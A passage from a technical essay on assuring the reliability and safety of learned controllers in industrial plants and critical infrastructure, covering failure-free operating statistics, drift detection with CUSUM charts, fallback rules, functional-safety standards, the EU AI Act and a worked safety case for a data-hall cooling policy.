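Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A record of T hours without failure therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about

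3/T.

To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 hours, one unit must run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without failing. If it fails once in that time, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/T, where T is the number of operating hours, and the required operating time rises to 54 years.

A failure-free record supports an average time between failures of only a third of the record's length. Even if the 35-day run at ENEOS had no failures, it would support a rate of one failure every 12 days. A policy that engineers replace daily has a record of only 24 hours, which supports a rate of 0.125 failures per hour, or one every eight hours.

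The original argument concerned aircraft and other systems where software failures can kill. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would have to run one copy for 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a failure.

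Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after t₀ hours without failure. With no other knowledge, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. An observer can claim a much higher chance only by starting with strong beliefs from another source, and those beliefs also need evidence.

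Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults appear first. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, almost 12 times as much testing improved the average time to failure by a factor of less than four. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining a policy creates the same difficulty, because the new parameters can change how it behaves in situations that the old policy handled well.

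Most infrastructure controllers do not need aircraft-level reliability on their own. If a controller causes a dangerous demand once in 100,000 hours, and an independent protection system fails on one demand in 100, an unprotected event occurs once in 10 million hours. A trial is much more useful when the controller has to meet only the lower requirement, but it would still take 34 years, which is too long for most operators to wait.

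The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful. Suppose a cooling policy fails only in extreme heat, which makes up 1% of its operating hours. A record of 300,000 failure-free hours includes 3,000 hours of extreme heat, enough to support a claim that the failure rate in those conditions is no higher than 1 in 1,000 hours. If a hot year doubles the hours of extreme heat, the expected number of failures doubles too. Salako and Zhao warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic.

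### Pooling sites and versions

Thirty-four plants running the same policy would accumulate 300,000 hours in about a year, but the pooled limit of 1 failure in 100,000 hours applies to the average plant. The average could be within the limit even if one plant failed about three times a year and the other 33 never failed. To apply the limit to every plant, engineers have to show that the plants are alike in ways that affect failure. If the plants all share one climate, a mild summer leaves all 34 untested in extreme heat.

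Pooling operating records from different versions of a retrained policy is harder to justify. If a policy is retrained daily and runs for a year without a failure, the record supports an average rate of no more than about one failure in four months. That rate is an average across the versions the retraining process produces, and it holds only while the process and the plant stay the same. Tomorrow's version could still be unusually bad.

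Engineers may reply that each version is an improvement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how much confidence this argument needs. If the old system fails on a fraction p of demands, and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the expected failure probability of the new one could be as high as

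1 − (1 − p)c.

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.99, this is 0.011. A 1% doubt about the improvement makes the worst case 11 times as bad as the old system. This extreme result assumes that a worse system might fail every time, which engineers could often rule out by testing.

Starting from the old system's record can understate a new system's risk, even if the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old software was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1 demand in 100. If it passes 1,000 tests, it is almost certainly perfect, and its expected failure probability is about 4 in 10 million. Now suppose an update means that the software, if faulty, would fail on only 1 demand in 1,000. Faulty software would then have a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests, so if the updated software passes them, its expected failure probability is about 3 in 10,000. Using the old starting beliefs for the updated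 software would understate its risk by a factor of about 600.

Evidence collected before conditions change still has some value afterwards. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and 80% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season. The assessor wants to show that it is below 1 in 1,000 in summer. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. The car's software does not change, so this figure does not apply directly to a retrained policy.

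### Stress tests and rare-event simulation

Stress testing, which runs a controller under unusually hard conditions, can find faults quickly. Estimating a failure rate from the results requires knowing how often those conditions occur in operation and how the test relates to them. Engineers can often assume that a beam holding two tonnes will also hold one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software lacks this continuity, so they regard stress testing mainly as a debugging aid. A policy that works at 40 °C may still fail at 32 °C if an unusual combination of equipment is running.

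Rare-event simulation deliberately creates difficult cases and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a severe heatwave affects one day in 1,000. Engineers simulate 1,000 heatwave days and the policy fails on 50 of them. Heatwaves then contribute

0.001 × 50/1,000 = 0.00005

failures per day, or one in 20,000 days. Ordinary simulation would need about 20,000 days to produce just one such failure. This correction is another use of importance sampling, but here the engineers choose which cases to sample, so it can reduce the variance.

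The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of heatwaves. If they actually affect one day in 200, the failure rate is five times higher than estimated. The simulator must also represent the plant accurately in extreme heat, where real data are scarcest. The estimate also excludes failures from causes that nobody thought to simulate, such as a technician connecting two sensors the wrong way round.

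### Expanding without claiming too much

Staged use makes the statistical problem smaller because each stage has to justify confidence only in the next. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new aircraft. Test flights, with other evidence, may support a claim about a few aircraft for six months, though not one about a fleet's whole lifetime. If those six months go well, they support a claim about a larger fleet for the next six. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this idea for driverless cars.

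Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how fast to expand. The chance of completing the next stage without failure is 50% if it adds as many operating hours as all the earlier stages together, and 91% if it adds a tenth as many. Both figures apply only when there is no other evidence of reliability.

Even in a slow rollout, the first stage has no operating record, so engineers have to justify its safety with guards, tests of the fallback controller, and limits on how much harm the policy could do. Each later stage must also resemble the earlier ones, so a year of operation in Norway would be a weak reason to expand to Singapore.

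### Detecting drift with a CUSUM chart

A record also goes out of date when the plant changes, so operators need to know when that happens. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until they become hard to explain by chance. Let y be the difference between a measurement and its expected value, divided by its normal standard deviation. The measurement might be the power used by a chiller and the expected value a model's prediction. After each sample, the program updates two sums:

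C⁺ ← max(0, C⁺ + y − k)
C⁻ ← max(0, C⁻ − y − k).

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm if either of its cumulative sums, C⁺ for upward shifts or C⁻ for downward shifts, exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k, subtracted from each deviation, stops ordinary noise from building up. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, both in standard deviations, an upward shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 per sample to C⁺ on average, so C⁺ should reach 5 after about ten samples.

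*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives exact averages of 10.38 samples to detect that shift and 465.44 samples between false alarms. A standard approximation gives 10.3 and 469, so the figures look right. At one sample every five minutes, the chart detects the shift in 52 minutes on average and raises a false alarm about every 39 hours. A chart that alarms only when a single reading is three standard deviations from normal would take 44 samples, or more than three and a half hours, to detect the same shift.

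A false alarm every 39 hours may be acceptable for one signal, but 20 independent signals would produce one about every two hours, and operators would soon ignore the alarms. Raising h to 10 is much better here. By the same approximation, detection then takes about 20 samples (100 minutes), but each signal produces a false alarm only about every eight months.

These figures assume that successive samples are independent, which is rarely true in a plant. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) that one disturbance affects many readings if sensors sample faster than the plant absorbs it. For example, a passing spell of humid air might keep a reading one standard deviation high for an hour, which adds about 6 to C⁺ and causes a false alarm.

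One remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and chart only the prediction errors. This makes the charted values independent but can hide the drift. Suppose each deviation from the average equals 90% of the previous one plus new noise. When the average shifts by one standard deviation of the readings, the first prediction error averages 2.3 times the standard deviation of the noise. The prediction then adapts, and later errors average 0.23 times that standard deviation. This is below the allowance of 0.5, so the sum no longer rises steadily, and detection takes roughly 13 hours instead of 52 minutes.

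Another remedy is to keep the original readings and set the threshold by simulating correlated data. Engineers can also sample less often. Hourly samples are closer to independent, but collecting ten of them takes ten hours. Larsen and colleagues propose testing a moving window of prediction errors for the pattern that a shift leaves. In simulations, their method performed about as well as a well-tuned CUSUM chart and was more likely to identify when the shift occurred, which helps plant engineers because they can compare the date with the maintenance log.

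### Tests for hidden underperformance

Drift detection cannot find a policy that has been poor since the first day, because nothing has changed. In the two-chiller plant, the policy keeps the plant in configuration A and earns a reward of 1 per step. A is the better choice if configuration B would earn 0.9, but a local optimum if B would earn 1.2. The log is the same in both cases, so engineers cannot tell them apart without something to compare the policy with.

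Operators can alternate the learned controller with another controller, as the BCOOLER trials did. The trial needs enough days to distinguish a real difference from ordinary variation. If energy use varies by 5% between otherwise similar days, an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 100 days with each controller. The other controller must also behave differently. If both stay in configuration A, they will perform the same and the trial will not reveal the better configuration.

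An independent optimiser can check the controller without experiments on the plant. For example, a model-based planner could search each week for a cheaper way to have met the same demand. If it keeps finding large savings, engineers should investigate, but they should not assume the savings are real, because they may come from an error in the planner's model.

Training several policies and choosing the best has a similar problem. The DCVerse software keeps a collection of policies from different algorithms and training runs, which makes it less likely that all of them are stuck at the same local optimum. But if ten policies are equally good and the simulator's estimate of each has an independent error of 2%, the best-looking one will appear about 3% better than average by chance. A final test on the plant, or at least in a different simulator, would expose this false advantage.

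Bounded exploration means trying the alternative on the plant itself, within limits that the operators set in advance. In the two-chiller plant, they might allow a trial of B on a mild day, with the guard active and an engineer watching. A visit to B has to last 41 steps to recover its switching costs, but a much shorter one can show whether B earns more per step. If the reward varies by only 0.2 per step, four steps in B are enough for its advantage of 0.2 to reach twice its standard error. The short trial loses money, but engineers can use it to calculate that a longer stay would be profitable, provided they separate the switching costs from the reward in B.

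### Rules for fallback, retraining and return to service

Before the policy goes live, operators should agree on when to remove it from control. The system should switch automatically to the fallback controller if a measurement crosses a safety limit, the policy misses its deadline, or two sensors for the same quantity disagree by more than a set amount. A CUSUM alarm should normally start an investigation instead, because some alarms will be false. A person should decide when to return control to the policy, because with an automatic return the plant may switch back and forth between controllers.

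The fallback controller needs regular tests because a fault in it can stay hidden until someone needs it. If it develops such a fault once every five years on average and operators test it once a year, it will be out of order about 10% of the time. With monthly tests, this falls to less than 1%.

Engineers should find the cause of a problem before they retrain. If a sensor has drifted, retraining would fit the policy to false readings, so they should repair the sensor and exclude its bad data. If a contractor has replaced a valve, records from the old valve may be unsuitable for training the new policy. If the controller learns continually, they should stop its updates and save its parameters as soon as an investigation begins. They should also not install a new version on the same day as other maintenance, and should keep the old version available.

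A retrained policy should go back through simulation and shadow mode before it regains limited authority. If engineers have only repaired a sensor, a shorter check may be enough. In either case, starting both CUSUM sums at half the threshold makes the chart more sensitive after the restart. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 52 minutes to 32, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 39 hours to 36.

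The length of the trial should depend on the failure rate that the operators can accept. If they can tolerate one forced switch to the fallback controller every 30 days, the 3/T rule requires 90 days without one. If the engineers change the policy on day 60, the count starts again, unless they can justify pooling the data from both versions.

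## What standards, regulators and safety cases require

Operators can decide how many switches to the fallback controller they will tolerate, but standards and laws may limit that choice where a failure could injure people or interrupt a public service. Laws are binding, standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them, and official guidance is advisory.

### Safety integrity levels

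Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly, such as a system that closes a fuel valve when the pressure is too high. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes IEC 61508 as the basic functional safety standard for all kinds of industry. Engineers use it to work out how much each protective function must reduce a risk, then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

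| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use | Probability of failing when needed, in occasional use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

In continuous use, even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years. Supporting that rate by operation alone takes 34 failure-free years. For software, the standard therefore relies mainly on development and testing methods, which become stricter at higher levels. Many of these methods assume that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it, but a neural network has no line of code for "keep the hall below 27 °C". Mariani noted in 2023 that there was little guidance on specifying, designing or verifying AI for safety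 functions.

### Keeping the policy outside the protection function

Keeping the learned policy in the supervisory layer avoids this problem, because engineers can then retrain it without certifying the protection system again.

IEC 61508 permits this only if the control system is independent of the protection system and engineers have evidence for the dangerous failure rate they assume for the control system. They may not assume a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. If a learned policy replaces an existing controller, they cannot simply reuse the old controller's figure.

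Frequent demands can undermine the arrangement even if the two systems share no parts. The standard counts a protection function as being in occasional use only if it has to act no more than once a year. Suppose a pressure trip develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test it once a year. On average, a fault has existed for half a year when they find it, so the probability that the trip fails when needed is about

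2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.009,

which meets SIL 2. If a learned policy runs the plant closer to the pressure limit and triggers the trip twice a year, the hourly column applies, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ meets only SIL 1. The protection system has dropped a level although nobody has touched it. Operators can catch this by comparing the number of trips each year with the number that the safety analysis assumed.

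Some sector rules also cover changes like this without mentioning AI. Under section 50.59 of the US nuclear regulations, for example, a plant needs the regulator's approval for a change that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed. North American grid operators must meet the reliability standards of NERC, the continent's grid reliability body, whatever software they use.

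### Standards written for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three ways of combining AI with functional safety: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Most of the plants discussed so far use the second arrangement. TR 5469 is a technical report that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements, so a company cannot show that its controller complies with it.

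A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, lists the same three uses in the scope of the series, along with material on machine learning and on how security threats affect safety. The requirements part entered the work programme in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is final, engineers can use the drafts for ideas but have no settled requirements to meet.

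### Advice from nine government agencies

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business systems.

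CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model can drift, becoming less accurate when the production process changes. They advise operators to set safe operating bounds, log the model's inputs and outputs, and watch for anomalies. The log should also distinguish the AI's commands from those of people and other machines. With such a log, the operator of the hypothetical data hall would have seen that the policy had overwritten the 7 °C set point.

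The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Taken literally, this would rule out the way most learned controllers work, since a policy that acts every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day. But the agencies also suggest adding points where people can intervene, triggered by a safety threshold or a second sensor, which is more realistic for a cooling plant. They want staff to keep their manual skills and learn to check AI outputs against other instruments.

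The agencies' most concrete advice is on fallback. They say operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control, plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and add its possible failures to their existing safety and incident procedures. They do not suggest numerical thresholds, which would differ from plant to plant.

### When a controller counts as a safety component in the EU

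The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists such systems, including AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The controller of the ENEOS column would fall outside this category if it were in Europe, because the list does not include making an ingredient for synthetic rubber, however hazardous the process.

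In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

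A developer therefore can't avoid the rules just by describing a controller as an energy saver, because what matters is the effect of its failure. The new definition mentions danger to property, but the clause that overrides the exemption mentions only health and safety. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about a cooling policy that could destroy servers without hurting anyone.

In examples based on draft guidelines, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* web page lists a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic flow. By that reasoning, a European version of the learned speed-limit controller on Interstate 24 would probably be high-risk.

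The examples for electricity grids are harder to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for an operator to check is not. The Commission also excludes a forecasting system whose errors could affect grid stability, because it sees no direct link to harm. A similar argument could exclude a controller that causes frequent trips, since harm occurs only if the protection system also fails.

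These examples may change. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission presented the draft guidelines in May 2026 with no formal timetable for adopting them, and even the final version will not be binding.

### Duties from December 2027

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties on systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2) and Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. RTR, the Austrian regulator, confirms that this group includes critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

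The provider, usually the company that develops the system, will have to manage its risks, use suitable training and test data, keep technical documentation and run a quality management system. Under Article 15, the system must be as resilient as possible to faults in itself and its environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this, but the article does not require them. The provider must also assess whether the system complies. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve an outside assessment body, so the developer of a learned grid controller would assess the controller itself.

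Controllers in service before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption gives private operators a reason to keep an old policy, even if the plant has changed and the policy needs replacing. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on newer data would count as a significant change.

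### Updates, drift and hidden underperformance

The table compares how these instruments deal with three problems from earlier sections.

| Instrument | Force | Updates after approval | Gradual drift | Safe but needlessly poor policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Voluntary standard | Engineers analyse the effect on safety before a modification | Regular tests of the protection function, not of the policy | Not covered |
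| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Guidance from CISA and partners | Voluntary advice | Test in simulation before deployment | Operating bounds, anomaly detection, thresholds for fallback | Performance targets |
| EU AI Act | Binding on high-risk systems | New assessment after a substantial modification | Monitoring by the provider | Not covered unless it affects compliance |

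The EU rule on updates makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Under Article 43(4), changes to such a system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. This makes continual learning legally possible, since a provider could not repeat the assessment every time the policy changes. But instead of justifying each policy separately, the provider would need evidence that every policy the learning process can produce is acceptable, for instance because a fixed guard limits them all.

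The same article is less helpful when the plant changes but the policy does not. If a contractor fits a valve twice as strong, the AI system has not been modified, so the article does not clearly require a new assessment. Detecting the problem then depends on the provider's monitoring, although the plant's operator is more likely to know about the valve.

A policy stuck at a local optimum can also meet its performance target. In one fictional example from CISA and its partners, a maintenance system succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25%. A system that achieves 25% would pass even if another could achieve 50%. The agencies advise checking whether an established technology would do the job, but this comparison happens before AI is chosen and installed.

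### AMLAS-RL and a simulated delivery vehicle

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument for a learned controller may therefore no longer hold when the environment changes.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) introduces AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for reinforcement learning. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety claim, detailed requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. A reinforcement-learning program generates its own data, so the data stage produces plans for training and testing instead of fixed datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

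They demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Reached the goal (at least 60% required) | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions (at most 10% allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
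| Verifiers, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The policy passed both general tests but failed the targeted one, so Imrie and colleagues concluded that the developers should go back to the data stage. For a cooling plant, a similar test might start with a broken chiller or an empty storage tank.

The example also shows how a well-organised safety case can overstate its evidence. An average of 15.9 steps does not show that individual missions stay within 20. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 57% to 63%, so the policy may not meet the 60% requirement even with random starts. The formulas for a further mathematical check also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed they would require collisions in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a typing error, since the reported results are sensible,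 but an independent reviewer should catch such mistakes.

AMLAS-RL covers development better than operation after deployment. It has developers repeat earlier stages when a test fails and, once the system is deployed, log the sequence of actions around each detected failure. But a policy that slowly loses its safety margin may produce no failure to log. Imrie and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Bragg and Habli (2018) that includes continuous monitoring and safe reconfiguration, but only as a high-level argument.

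### A short safety case for a cooling controller

Suppose the operator of the hypothetical data hall adds an automatic switch to the fallback controller at 27 °C, using separate sensors. The main claim is that the learned policy will cause the hall to exceed 28 °C no more than once in 100 years. Four smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The policy lets the hall reach 27 °C at most once a year | Three years of operation without such an event | Retraining, new servers, a drifting sensor |
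| 2. The switch fails at most once in 100 attempts | Failure data for its parts, monthly tests | A sensor or power supply shared with the policy |
| 3. After the switch, the hall stays below 28 °C | A test at full load on a hot day | Fouled chillers, servers that heat the hall faster |
| 4. Operators find out when claims 1 to 3 stop being true | Drift alarms, maintenance records, a list of changes that require new tests | Ignored alarms, unrecorded work |

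Together, the first two claims give one unprotected event in 100 years. The third is consistent with the earlier incident, in which switching at 27 °C would have limited the peak to about 27.75 °C.

The calculation assumes that the policy and the switch fail independently. If 5% of demands came from a faulty sensor that also disabled the switch, unprotected events would occur about once in 17 years. The second claim therefore needs a check of the wiring and power supplies as well as reliability data. Monthly tests alone would take too long, because 300 successful tests, enough to support a failure rate of 1 in 100, would take 25 years.

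On the first day there is no operating record, so the operator cannot make the main claim. If the temperature stays below 27 °C for three months, the record supports a rate of at most 12 demands a year, or about one unprotected event every eight years. Until the record is longer, engineers could stay on site or set the switch at a lower temperature.

Dividing the argument this way shows what to retest after a change. Retraining the policy removes the operating evidence for claim 1 but does not affect claims 2 and 3. Fouling affects claim 3 even if the policy is frozen. An operator who expects to retrain often should rely as little as possible on claim 1 and put more effort into the switch and the fallback controller.

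A policy could satisfy all four claims by keeping the hall cool, yet still waste energy. The operator could add a separate performance claim, supported by a yearly trial against another controller. On a power grid, a policy that fails to intervene can let a blackout spread, so the safety case itself should include that comparison.
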